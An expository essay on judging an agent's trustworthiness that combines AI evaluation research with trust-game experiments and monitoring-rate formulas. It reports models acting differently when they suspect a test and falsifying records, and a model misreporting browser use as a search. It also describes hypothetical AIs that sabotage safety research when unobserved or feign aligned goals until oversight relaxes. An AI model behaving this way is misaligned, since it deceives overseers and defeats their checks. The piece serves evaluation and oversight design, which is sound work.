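Awareness of being tested can make a model more or less likely to act harmfully. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered three open models internally to make them reason more or less often about being tested. In one of them, QwQ, the share of answers with such reasoning started at 18 percent, and the alterations raised it to 58 percent or lowered it to below 1 percent. The models' responses to simple harmful requests changed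 little. In tasks that involved using tools, making the Qwen3 model less aware of testing doubled how often it carried out harmful requests about real targets. When the targets were obviously fictional, however, more awareness led to more harmful actions.

An agent that knows it is being tested has a reason to behave well, because somebody is watching, but also a reason not to worry, because nobody will get hurt. Similarly, a manager who notices that the money in the till is stage money may handle it carelessly, but that wouldn't show how he treats real money.

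Nayan and colleagues' results also fit this account. They gave 35 models 200 harmful requests and varied the wording around them:

| What the prompt added | Average share of harmful requests the models complied with |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.0% |
| A grader will assess the answer | 13.2% |
| The situation is real | 12.2% |

On average, models complied less when the situation was real, and the drop was slightly larger than when they expected a grader. If they behaved well only because somebody was assessing them, we would expect them to comply more when the situation was real. Framing the request as hypothetical had little effect on average, but it raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one older model.

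*When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. Seven open models filled in records, such as a tax return or a report of water damage in a house, from facts they could look up. Some prompts stated that the task was an evaluation. On average, the models falsified 32.4 percent of records without this disclosure and 25.4 percent with it. The rate fell in about a third of the 35 combinations of model and task and rose in far fewer, but most of the decreases were not consistent across repeated runs.

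Having an excuse to falsify a record affected these models more than knowing that somebody was checking. In a simpler version of the task, Qi and colleagues gave the models an internal reporting rule that contradicted the facts, and distortion rose from 1.2 to 24.8 percent.

### Comparing what an agent does when it believes in the test

The experiments by Qi and Nayan suggest a remedy. An evaluator can run the same task twice, leading the agent to think it is a test in one run and real in the other, and compare the agent's behavior. She doesn't have to believe anything the agent says about itself, and a large difference between the runs is a clear warning.

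A small difference is harder to interpret, because the agent may not believe what it reads. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes models whose instructions stated that they were talking to real users. The estimated probability that they took the situation for a test was still between 15 and 55 percent. Suppose that 90 percent of runs take the task for a test when the prompt says so, and 40 percent still do when the prompt says it is real. Only half of the runs then differ in what the agent believes, so a true effect of 14 percentage points would show up as 7. In general,

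measured difference = (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) × true difference,

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>0</sub> are the shares of runs that take the task for a test under the two prompts. The 7-point drop in Qi and colleagues' experiment may therefore understate the effect of believing in the test. An evaluator could correct for this if she knew the two shares, but as Donnelly and colleagues found, there is no reliable way yet to learn what a model took a particular prompt to be.

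The worst case for this method is an agent that always suspects a test. It behaves equally well under both prompts, so the comparison shows no difference, just as it would for an agent that is always honest. The owner has the same problem if she tells the manager she is going away for a week and he doesn't believe her.

### Tests that resemble ordinary use

If agents recognise tests by how they look, evaluators can try to make tests look like ordinary use. Williams and colleagues took real conversations between users and an earlier model, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Since nobody had written the conversations as tests, they contained few of the usual signs of one. On these tests, measures of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real traffic, whereas on standard tests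 some of them could be hundreds of times higher.

Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts after each release by applying the same automated graders to the model's behaviour in real use. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When one became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method usually predicted the direction. For the kinds where a comparison was possible, it was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a standard set of difficult prompts.

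The forecasts of exact rates were rougher. Most were within a factor of two to five, but one was far too low. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce the real system closely enough. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming it would misbehave as often as the previous model had.

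Simulating ordinary conversations is also unlikely to reveal rare and serious misconduct. If a model did something catastrophic once in every ten million conversations, a simulation of one million would have only about a one in ten chance of including it. The evaluator might therefore add a temptation, but the temptation makes the test recognisable again.

The UK AI Security Institute ran into this difficulty when it tested whether models would sabotage research on AI safety. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a simulated workplace that closely imitated a real coding assistant, and compared its transcripts with records of their colleagues using that assistant. On everyday tasks, the models could hardly tell the two apart. The most accurate, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 percent of the time. But when the simulated task offered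 an opportunity for sabotage, the models recognised it as a test, and often pointed out that the situation was unusually sensitive and the stakes high.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but they acknowledge that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident of not getting caught. A better simulation may not solve the problem, because a model can recognize the test from the opportunity for sabotage itself. They point out that a model might also suspect a test when it meets a real opportunity in use. It may then behave well for that reason. This is somewhat reassuring while such opportunities are rare, but would become less so as models came to handle sensitive work every day.

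### Checking without warning

An unannounced check doesn't have to imitate anything. The owner leaves the shop as it is and counts the till on evenings she picks at random. This works only if the manager can't tell which evenings those are, so she can't always come on a Friday or ask him to stay late first. A week after announcing Volkswagen's violations, the Environmental Protection Agency told car makers that it would add tests under driving conditions it chose, so that they could no longer know exactly what a test would involve.

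How much an observer learns also depends on how often the agent expects to be checked. In Bracht and Feltovich's game, a selfish allocator who looked only one round ahead, and weighed his gain of 4 units against a possible loss of 5.2, would keep the money unless the chance that the next investor would see his record was above 77 percent. Frequent checks would make him behave well, so investors would learn little about his character. Occasional checks would reveal his character because he would be free to act as he liked, but investors would lose some money in the meantime.

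Random counts therefore show how the manager behaves when he faces a given risk of being caught. That is all the owner needs to know if she plans to keep counting at the same rate. But if she plans to stop, she is in the same position as an investor in the final round, and needs to know how he behaves when he expects no check. To find out, she has to examine something he didn't expect her to look at, such as last year's stock records, which show how much money the shop should have taken. She can surprise him only once, because afterwards he will know that she reads them.

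Random checks can also easily miss rare misconduct. If the manager stole on one evening in ten, thirty random counts would all come out clean only about 4 percent of the time. If he stole on one evening in a hundred, that would happen 74 percent of the time.

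## Combining words and conduct, and deciding how much to keep checking

The shop owner may now have the manager's promise, a reference from his last employer and ten unannounced counts of the till. She has to combine them into one judgement, then decide how often to count the till once he is in charge.

An investor in the trust game has the same two tasks. She needs better than even odds of a split, so if she starts at 40 percent, or odds of 2 to 3, her combined evidence must have a likelihood ratio above 1.5.

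### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Duffy and Feltovich (2006), in *Words, Deeds, and Lies*, showed players a message and a past action side by side, which their earlier experiment had not done. The games and the kind of subjects were the same as before. In six of the twelve sessions the receiver saw the sender's previous message too, and so could tell whether she had kept her word. The counts for the prisoner's dilemma in those six sessions give these ratios:

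| What the receiver saw | Number of cases | Sender then cooperated | Likelihood ratio for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promise to cooperate | 339 | 54% | 1.6 |
| Cooperation last round | 219 | 77% | 4.7 |
| A promise, and cooperation last round | 193 | 83% | 7.0 |
| A promise, but defection last round | 146 | 14% | 0.2 |
| "I will defect", but cooperation last round | 26 | 31% | 0.6 |
| "I will defect", and defection last round | 115 | 10% | 0.15 |

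Suppose the investor has the allocator's promise and knows that he dealt fairly with somebody else last time. If she applies these ratios, the promise raises her estimate from 40 to 52 percent, and the fair dealing raises it to 83 percent. Her combined ratio is 1.6 times 4.7, or 7.5. The actual ratio for the two together was 7.0, which gives 82 percent, so multiplying was nearly right.

Borrowing ratios from another game is a bigger risk than getting the arithmetic wrong. In Bracht and Feltovich's trust game, messages alone made no clear difference. A split that the allocator knew the next investor would see was only weak evidence of what the allocator would do in private, with a ratio of about 1.5. With those figures, she is exactly at her break-even point.

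### Evidence with a common cause

The rule that always holds is

ratio for *A* and *B* together = ratio for *A* × ratio for *B* once *A* is known.

She may use *B*'s ordinary ratio in the second position only if *A* and *B* are independent given the hypothesis. This means that knowing *A* must not make *B* more or less likely, either among trustworthy agents or among untrustworthy ones. If two former employers praise the manager, but the second is only repeating what the first told him, the second reference has a ratio of 1, even if it would have been strong evidence on its own.

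An agent with a plan breaks this condition, because the plan produces both his words and his visible conduct. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2020) gives a wartime example. The Germans took over a Soviet spy network and kept its radios transmitting. At first they sent accurate and important reports, presumably so that Moscow would believe a false one when it mattered.

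Their experiment had the same structure. In each of twenty periods a sender told a receiver which of two states had come up, and the receiver learned afterwards whether this was true. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other. One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth, and the rest were people who earned more the more they misled the receiver. Receivers heard only that human senders lied about half the time on average.

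A receiver who took this to mean half the time in *every* period would give each true message a ratio of 2. Four true messages would then have a combined ratio of 16, which raises the chance that the sender is a truthful computer from 20 to 80 percent. But about 28 percent of the human senders told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth period. Someone following that plan was certain to send four true messages, so those messages did nothing to distinguish her from a computer. Even averaged over all human senders, the combined ratio was at most 1/0.28, or about 3.6, which raises the chance of a truthful computer to at most 47 percent. Most receivers showed no caution in the fifth period if they had not yet caught a lie, and telling the truth four times before lying earned more than any other tactic that Ettinger and Jehiel observed.

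The investor can allow for planners by counting them as a separate group. Say she thinks that 40 percent of allocators are trustworthy, 50 percent take the money whenever they can, and 10 percent promise and behave well until the sum is large enough. Promises and small fair deals can only help her rule out the middle group. If they ruled it out completely, her confidence that an allocator is trustworthy would be 40/(40 + 10), or 80 percent, and more evidence of that sort could not raise it. That is more than enough for the trust game. But if betrayal cost her 18 and a split gained her 2, she would need 90 percent confidence. To reach it, she would need evidence that a planner could not have arranged, such as records he did not expect her to read.

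### When words and conduct disagree

In Duffy and Feltovich's prisoner's dilemma, players did not cooperate more when receivers saw both a message and a past action than when receivers saw only one of them. Players cooperated in 35 percent of choices when receivers saw both, and in 39 percent when receivers also saw the old message. In the earlier experiment, the rate was about 40 percent with either kind of evidence alone and 22 percent with neither.

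The averages don't show how much the results depended on whether the message and the past action agreed. Players did at least as well as with a single signal when the two agreed, but about as badly as players who had seen nothing when they conflicted. This held for the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, but in chicken, agreement made no clear difference to cooperation or earnings.

The table also suggests that when a sender's words and earlier conduct conflict in the prisoner's dilemma, the unfavourable signal is usually right, whether it is the word or the deed. Senders in those sessions cooperated 42 percent of the time overall, and less often after either kind of conflict. However, there were only 26 cases of announced defection after cooperation.

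Duffy and Feltovich's statistical analysis complicates this. Once they allowed for lasting differences between people, a sender who had defected but now promised to cooperate was more likely to cooperate than one who had cooperated but now said he would defect. A likely explanation is that the past action mostly showed what sort of player the receiver had met, while the message was better evidence of what that player would do this time. An owner who already knows her manager well may therefore learn more than a stranger would from what he says he will do.

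### A checked record of past statements

A receiver who sees an old message next to the action that followed it can test the speaker's word without relying on it. To find out what this adds, it helps to look only at senders who had defected in the previous round, since their conduct was the same and only their honesty about it differed:

| What the sender did last round | Cooperated after a new promise | Cooperated after "I will defect" | Ratio for the promise |
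|---|---|---|---|
| Announced defection and defected | 14 of 53 (26%) | 4 of 69 (6%) | 2.1 |
| Promised cooperation and defected | 7 of 93 (8%) | 7 of 46 (15%) | 0.7 |

A promise was real evidence that someone would cooperate if she had been open about defecting, but not if she had just broken a promise. In the second case, it was perhaps slight evidence that she wouldn't. These groups cooperated only 18 and 14 times, so the ratios are rough.

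A listener who has compared a speaker's earlier statements with his conduct can rely on that record without circular reasoning, because it gives her evidence beyond his own word that he does what he says. In the same way, the manager's thirty notes about the till become evidence once the owner has counted the till on some of those evenings and found that the notes were right.

Receivers made poor use of the record. When a sender promised to cooperate, they cooperated 43 percent of the time, whether the sender had kept their last promise or had defected and been truthful about it. Senders who had kept their last promise kept the new one 85 percent of the time, but the truthful defectors did so only 26 percent of the time. Truthfulness about bad conduct is a reason to believe a sender's next admission, but not a reason to expect the sender to cooperate.

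The prospect of exposure also made senders more honest. Their messages in the prisoner's dilemma were true 64 percent of the time when the next receiver would see them, compared with 56 percent when she wouldn't. Some of this honesty disappeared in the last round, as with good conduct that depends on an audience. Senders who had kept their previous promise and made another cooperated about 85 percent of the time in earlier rounds but 70 percent in the last.

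A record is also evidence only about the kinds of statements that somebody could have checked. *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2020) reports an experiment in which experts advised investors. Reputation reduced the lies investors could detect afterwards but had no effect on those an expert could deny. If the manager has always been right about the till, the owner has learned little about whether to believe him when he says a customer was rude.

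### Trust as less frequent checking

Keeping such a record up to date requires *monitoring*, which means spending resources to find out what an agent did. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) treats trust as a decision to monitor less. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from the prisoner's dilemma to other games. Under this definition, an observer can measure trust by counting checks, without asking anyone how they feel. The definition also separates trust from cooperation, since a player may cooperate while checking her partner every round.

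Their models centre on two strategies for a repeated game:

- *Trust-based cooperation* starts as Tit-for-Tat and pays to check the partner every round. Once the partner's acts of cooperation outnumber his defections by a set threshold, it cooperates without looking, except that in each round it checks with probability *p*. If a check finds a defection, it goes back to Tit-for-Tat for good.
- *Trust-based defection* cooperates until the partner's threshold is reached, and defects in every round after that.

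Han and colleagues simulated 100 agents who tended to copy whoever had the higher payoff. The agents could use trust-based cooperation, Always Cooperate, Always Defect or ordinary Tit-for-Tat. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 1 point a round, and trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy when a check deducted up to about 0.3 points. Tit-for-Tat became less common because it lost points to a check every time, and when checks deducted much more, Always Defect became the most common.

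A moderate checking rate worked best, because agents who checked too often wasted money and those who checked too rarely let betrayers profit. Betrayers also dominated when games averaged only 20 rounds and the stakes were extremely high, because one successful betrayal gained more than cooperation could make up in the remaining rounds. The trusting strategy prevailed again when games were longer.

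Checking less has a second benefit when people make mistakes. Tit-for-Tat answers an accidental defection with a deliberate one, which can start a cycle of retaliation, whereas a truster who wasn't checking keeps cooperating. Perret and colleagues found that the trusting strategy raised cooperation in stag hunts only when mistakes were possible.

People check in much the same pattern. In *Trust, but verify?* (Goeschl and Jarke, 2014), 152 subjects played a twelve-round trust game with fixed partners. Investors who could check for free did so every time. When a check cost a third of their gain from a fair return, investors checked about half of the allocators' actions, often in early rounds and only occasionally later. These investors trusted as much as those who saw every action automatically, and the pairs earned as much in total, though more of it went to the allocators.

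### When betrayal pays

How often must a truster check to make betrayal unprofitable? Suppose a betrayer has just won her trust and *n* rounds remain. He earns the temptation payoff *T* in the first of them, because a check only finds a defection that has already happened. He earns it again in the second round if she did not check the first, which has probability 1 − *p*, in the third with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Once she catches him, both defect and he earns 0. His expected total, which is the corresponding term in Perret and colleagues' payoff formula, is

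*T* + *T*(1 − *p*) + … + *T*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> = *T*[1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>]/*p*.

If he goes on cooperating he earns 1 a round, or *n* in all. Betraying her now is therefore worse than never doing so if

*T*[1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>]/*p* < *n*.

With a temptation of 1.5, the condition gives these figures:

| Rounds left | Betrayal earns, if she checks 10% of rounds | Cooperation earns | Lowest checking rate that makes betrayal unprofitable |
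|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.9 | 50 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 9.8 | 10 | 9.4% |
| 5 | 6.1 | 5 | 20.4% |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2 | 67% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | None |

Very light checking is enough to deter betrayal while the agent has many future rounds to lose if caught. At a 10 percent checking rate, betrayal is a large expected loss for the agent with fifty rounds left, a slight loss with ten, and a gain with five.

A betrayer who can choose when to defect does even better. With fifty rounds left and 10 percent checks, his best plan is to cooperate for 46 rounds and defect in the last four, which earns him 51.2 instead of the 50 he would earn by cooperating throughout. So a truster who knows when the relationship will end should check more as the end approaches. In the last round she needs some other protection, such as holding back part of his pay until she has counted.

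It helps if nobody knows which round is the last. Suppose that after every round there is a probability *w* of another. A betrayer then expects *T*/[1 − *w*(1 − *p*)] and a cooperator 1/(1 − *w*), and betrayal fails to pay whenever

*p* > (*T* − 1)(1 − *w*)/*w*.

For games that last five more rounds on average, *w* is 0.8 and the necessary rate is 12.5 percent. The expected number of remaining rounds never changes, so this rate is enough to deter betrayal in every round.

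### Detectable and survivable betrayals

The calculation's most important assumption is that the truster can detect a betrayal and survive it. Han and colleagues assume that a check always reveals what the partner did. If checks miss half of all betrayals, *p* in the formula must be half the rate at which the truster checks, so she has to check twice as often for the same effect.

Checks come after a betrayal, so the truster must be able to survive the losses until the betrayer is caught. A betrayer who starts with fifty rounds left and faces a 10 percent chance of a check in each round gets about ten rounds of defection on average before he is caught or the game ends. Even a check in every round can't prevent the first betrayal, so no checking rate deters an agent who can gain more from one betrayal than from the whole future of the relationship. If the manager can empty the company's bank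 account and leave the country, counting the till more often won't stop him. The owner needs to limit how much the manager can withdraw or require a second signature.

Perret and colleagues compare the betrayer to an AI system that appears to share its developers' aims during training and pursues others once they relax their oversight. The cost of a check corresponds to the cost of an audit. The comparison fits the incentives well, but both assumptions are doubtful for such a system, which might hide what it did or do something nobody can undo.

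Some of the other assumptions put the truster at a disadvantage. The betrayer knows exactly when she starts to relax her checks, whereas a real betrayer would have to guess. An agent who loses her trust can never regain it, so a single honest mistake found by a check ends the cooperation.

### Keeping up the checks

The formula also assumes that the truster will keep checking at the chosen rate. But after fifty correct counts, the owner may think another check isn't worth an evening. Achim and Knoepfle (2025), in *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships*, model a donor, or anyone else who keeps renewing an agent's funding, who inspects only when she expects to learn enough to justify the effort.

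Her oversight then runs in cycles. Just after an inspection she knows how things stand, so she stops inspecting for a while. If the result was good, the agent relies on his reputation and makes little effort, and her trust declines until she starts to inspect at random. If it was bad, the relationship may end, or the agent may work hard until she inspects him again at a predictable time. Recovering from a bad result is easier if the agent can report his own progress, but his reports don't help when trust is high, because their interests then conflict too much.

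Achim and Knoepfle also find that cheaper inspections can make things worse. If a donor inspects too readily, the agent has less to gain from the relationship and may stop trying. If the donor could commit in advance, and the relationship was worth having, she would inspect at a fixed rate and the agent would always work. An owner who wants the deterrent effect should therefore set the number of counts beforehand, perhaps by paying an outside accountant for them, so that she isn't tempted to stop after a run of good results.

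### When an audit distorts what it examines

In the work discussed so far, an agent who expects a check behaves better. He may behave worse in *Do Actions Speak Louder than Words?* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2014), which shares its title with Duffy and Feltovich's first experiment.

In the model, two officials hold power in turn. The first knows a fact *θ*, such as the level of carbon emissions that the science supports, and sets a policy. He then sends a message to the second, who sets the next policy. She wants both policies to equal *θ*, while he wants both to equal *θ* + *b*. Each official's loss from a policy is the square of its distance from the policy that official wanted. Before he acts, she can either commit to hearing only his message or keep the right to examine what he did.

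If she relies on the message, he has no reason to disguise his policy and sets it at *θ* + *b*, which costs her *b*<sup>2</sup>. At worst his message is useless and she has to guess *θ*, which costs her on average its variance, Var(*θ*). If she audits, she can work out *θ* from his policy and set her own perfectly. But he knows she will draw conclusions from what he does, so he exaggerates. In the best equilibrium for her, he sets his policy at *θ* + 2*b*, which costs her 4*b*<sup>2</sup>. Giving up the audit is therefore better for her whenever

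*b*<sup>2</sup> + Var(*θ*) < 4*b*<sup>2</sup>, that is, *b* > √(Var(*θ*)/3).

With a variance of 3, the threshold is 1. At *b* = 2, her loss is at least 16 if she audits and at most 7 if she relies on the message. She does better relying on the message because he no longer distorts his policy to influence her. None of this gain comes from believing him more, since the calculation allows for a worthless message.

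The result reverses when each official wants a higher figure only for the policy he sets himself, as when successive managers each like their own perks but not their successor's. The first official is still tempted to set his policy too high, but he now also wants to make *θ* look low so that his successor will spend less. In the model these two pressures cancel out exactly, so he sets his policy at *θ*, and she gets everything she wants by auditing.

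An owner can apply this by asking how the manager would change his behavior if he knew she was studying it. A thief who expects a count leaves the money in the till, so she should count it. But if he always wants more stock than the shop needs, and she bases next year's stock budget on this year's orders, he will over-order to persuade her. She may do better to ask him for a figure, discount it heavily and ignore his orders when setting the budget. This requires her to commit to ignoring them. Anderlini and colleagues think that politicians usually can't make this kind of commitment, because a new government can always open an investigation into the last one.

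### A decision procedure

1. Work out the break-even probability from the stakes. If betrayal would lose *L* and good conduct would gain *G*, relying on the agent pays when the chance of good conduct is above *L*/(*L* + *G*).
2. Start from how often similar agents behave well in similar situations, and set aside a separate share for those who would behave well only until it paid to stop.
3. Multiply in each piece of evidence, using its ratio given what is already known. Anything a planner would have arranged counts for nothing against the planner.
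4. If the result falls short, look for evidence the agent could not have prepared, or reduce the stake until the break-even probability is low enough.
5. Before relying on later checks, ask whether they would reveal a betrayal and whether its victim could bear the loss. If either answer is no, put a limit on what the agent can do.
6. Otherwise choose a checking rate that makes betrayal unprofitable, commit to it, and keep the dates unpredictable. Raise the rate as a known end approaches, and hold something back for the last round.
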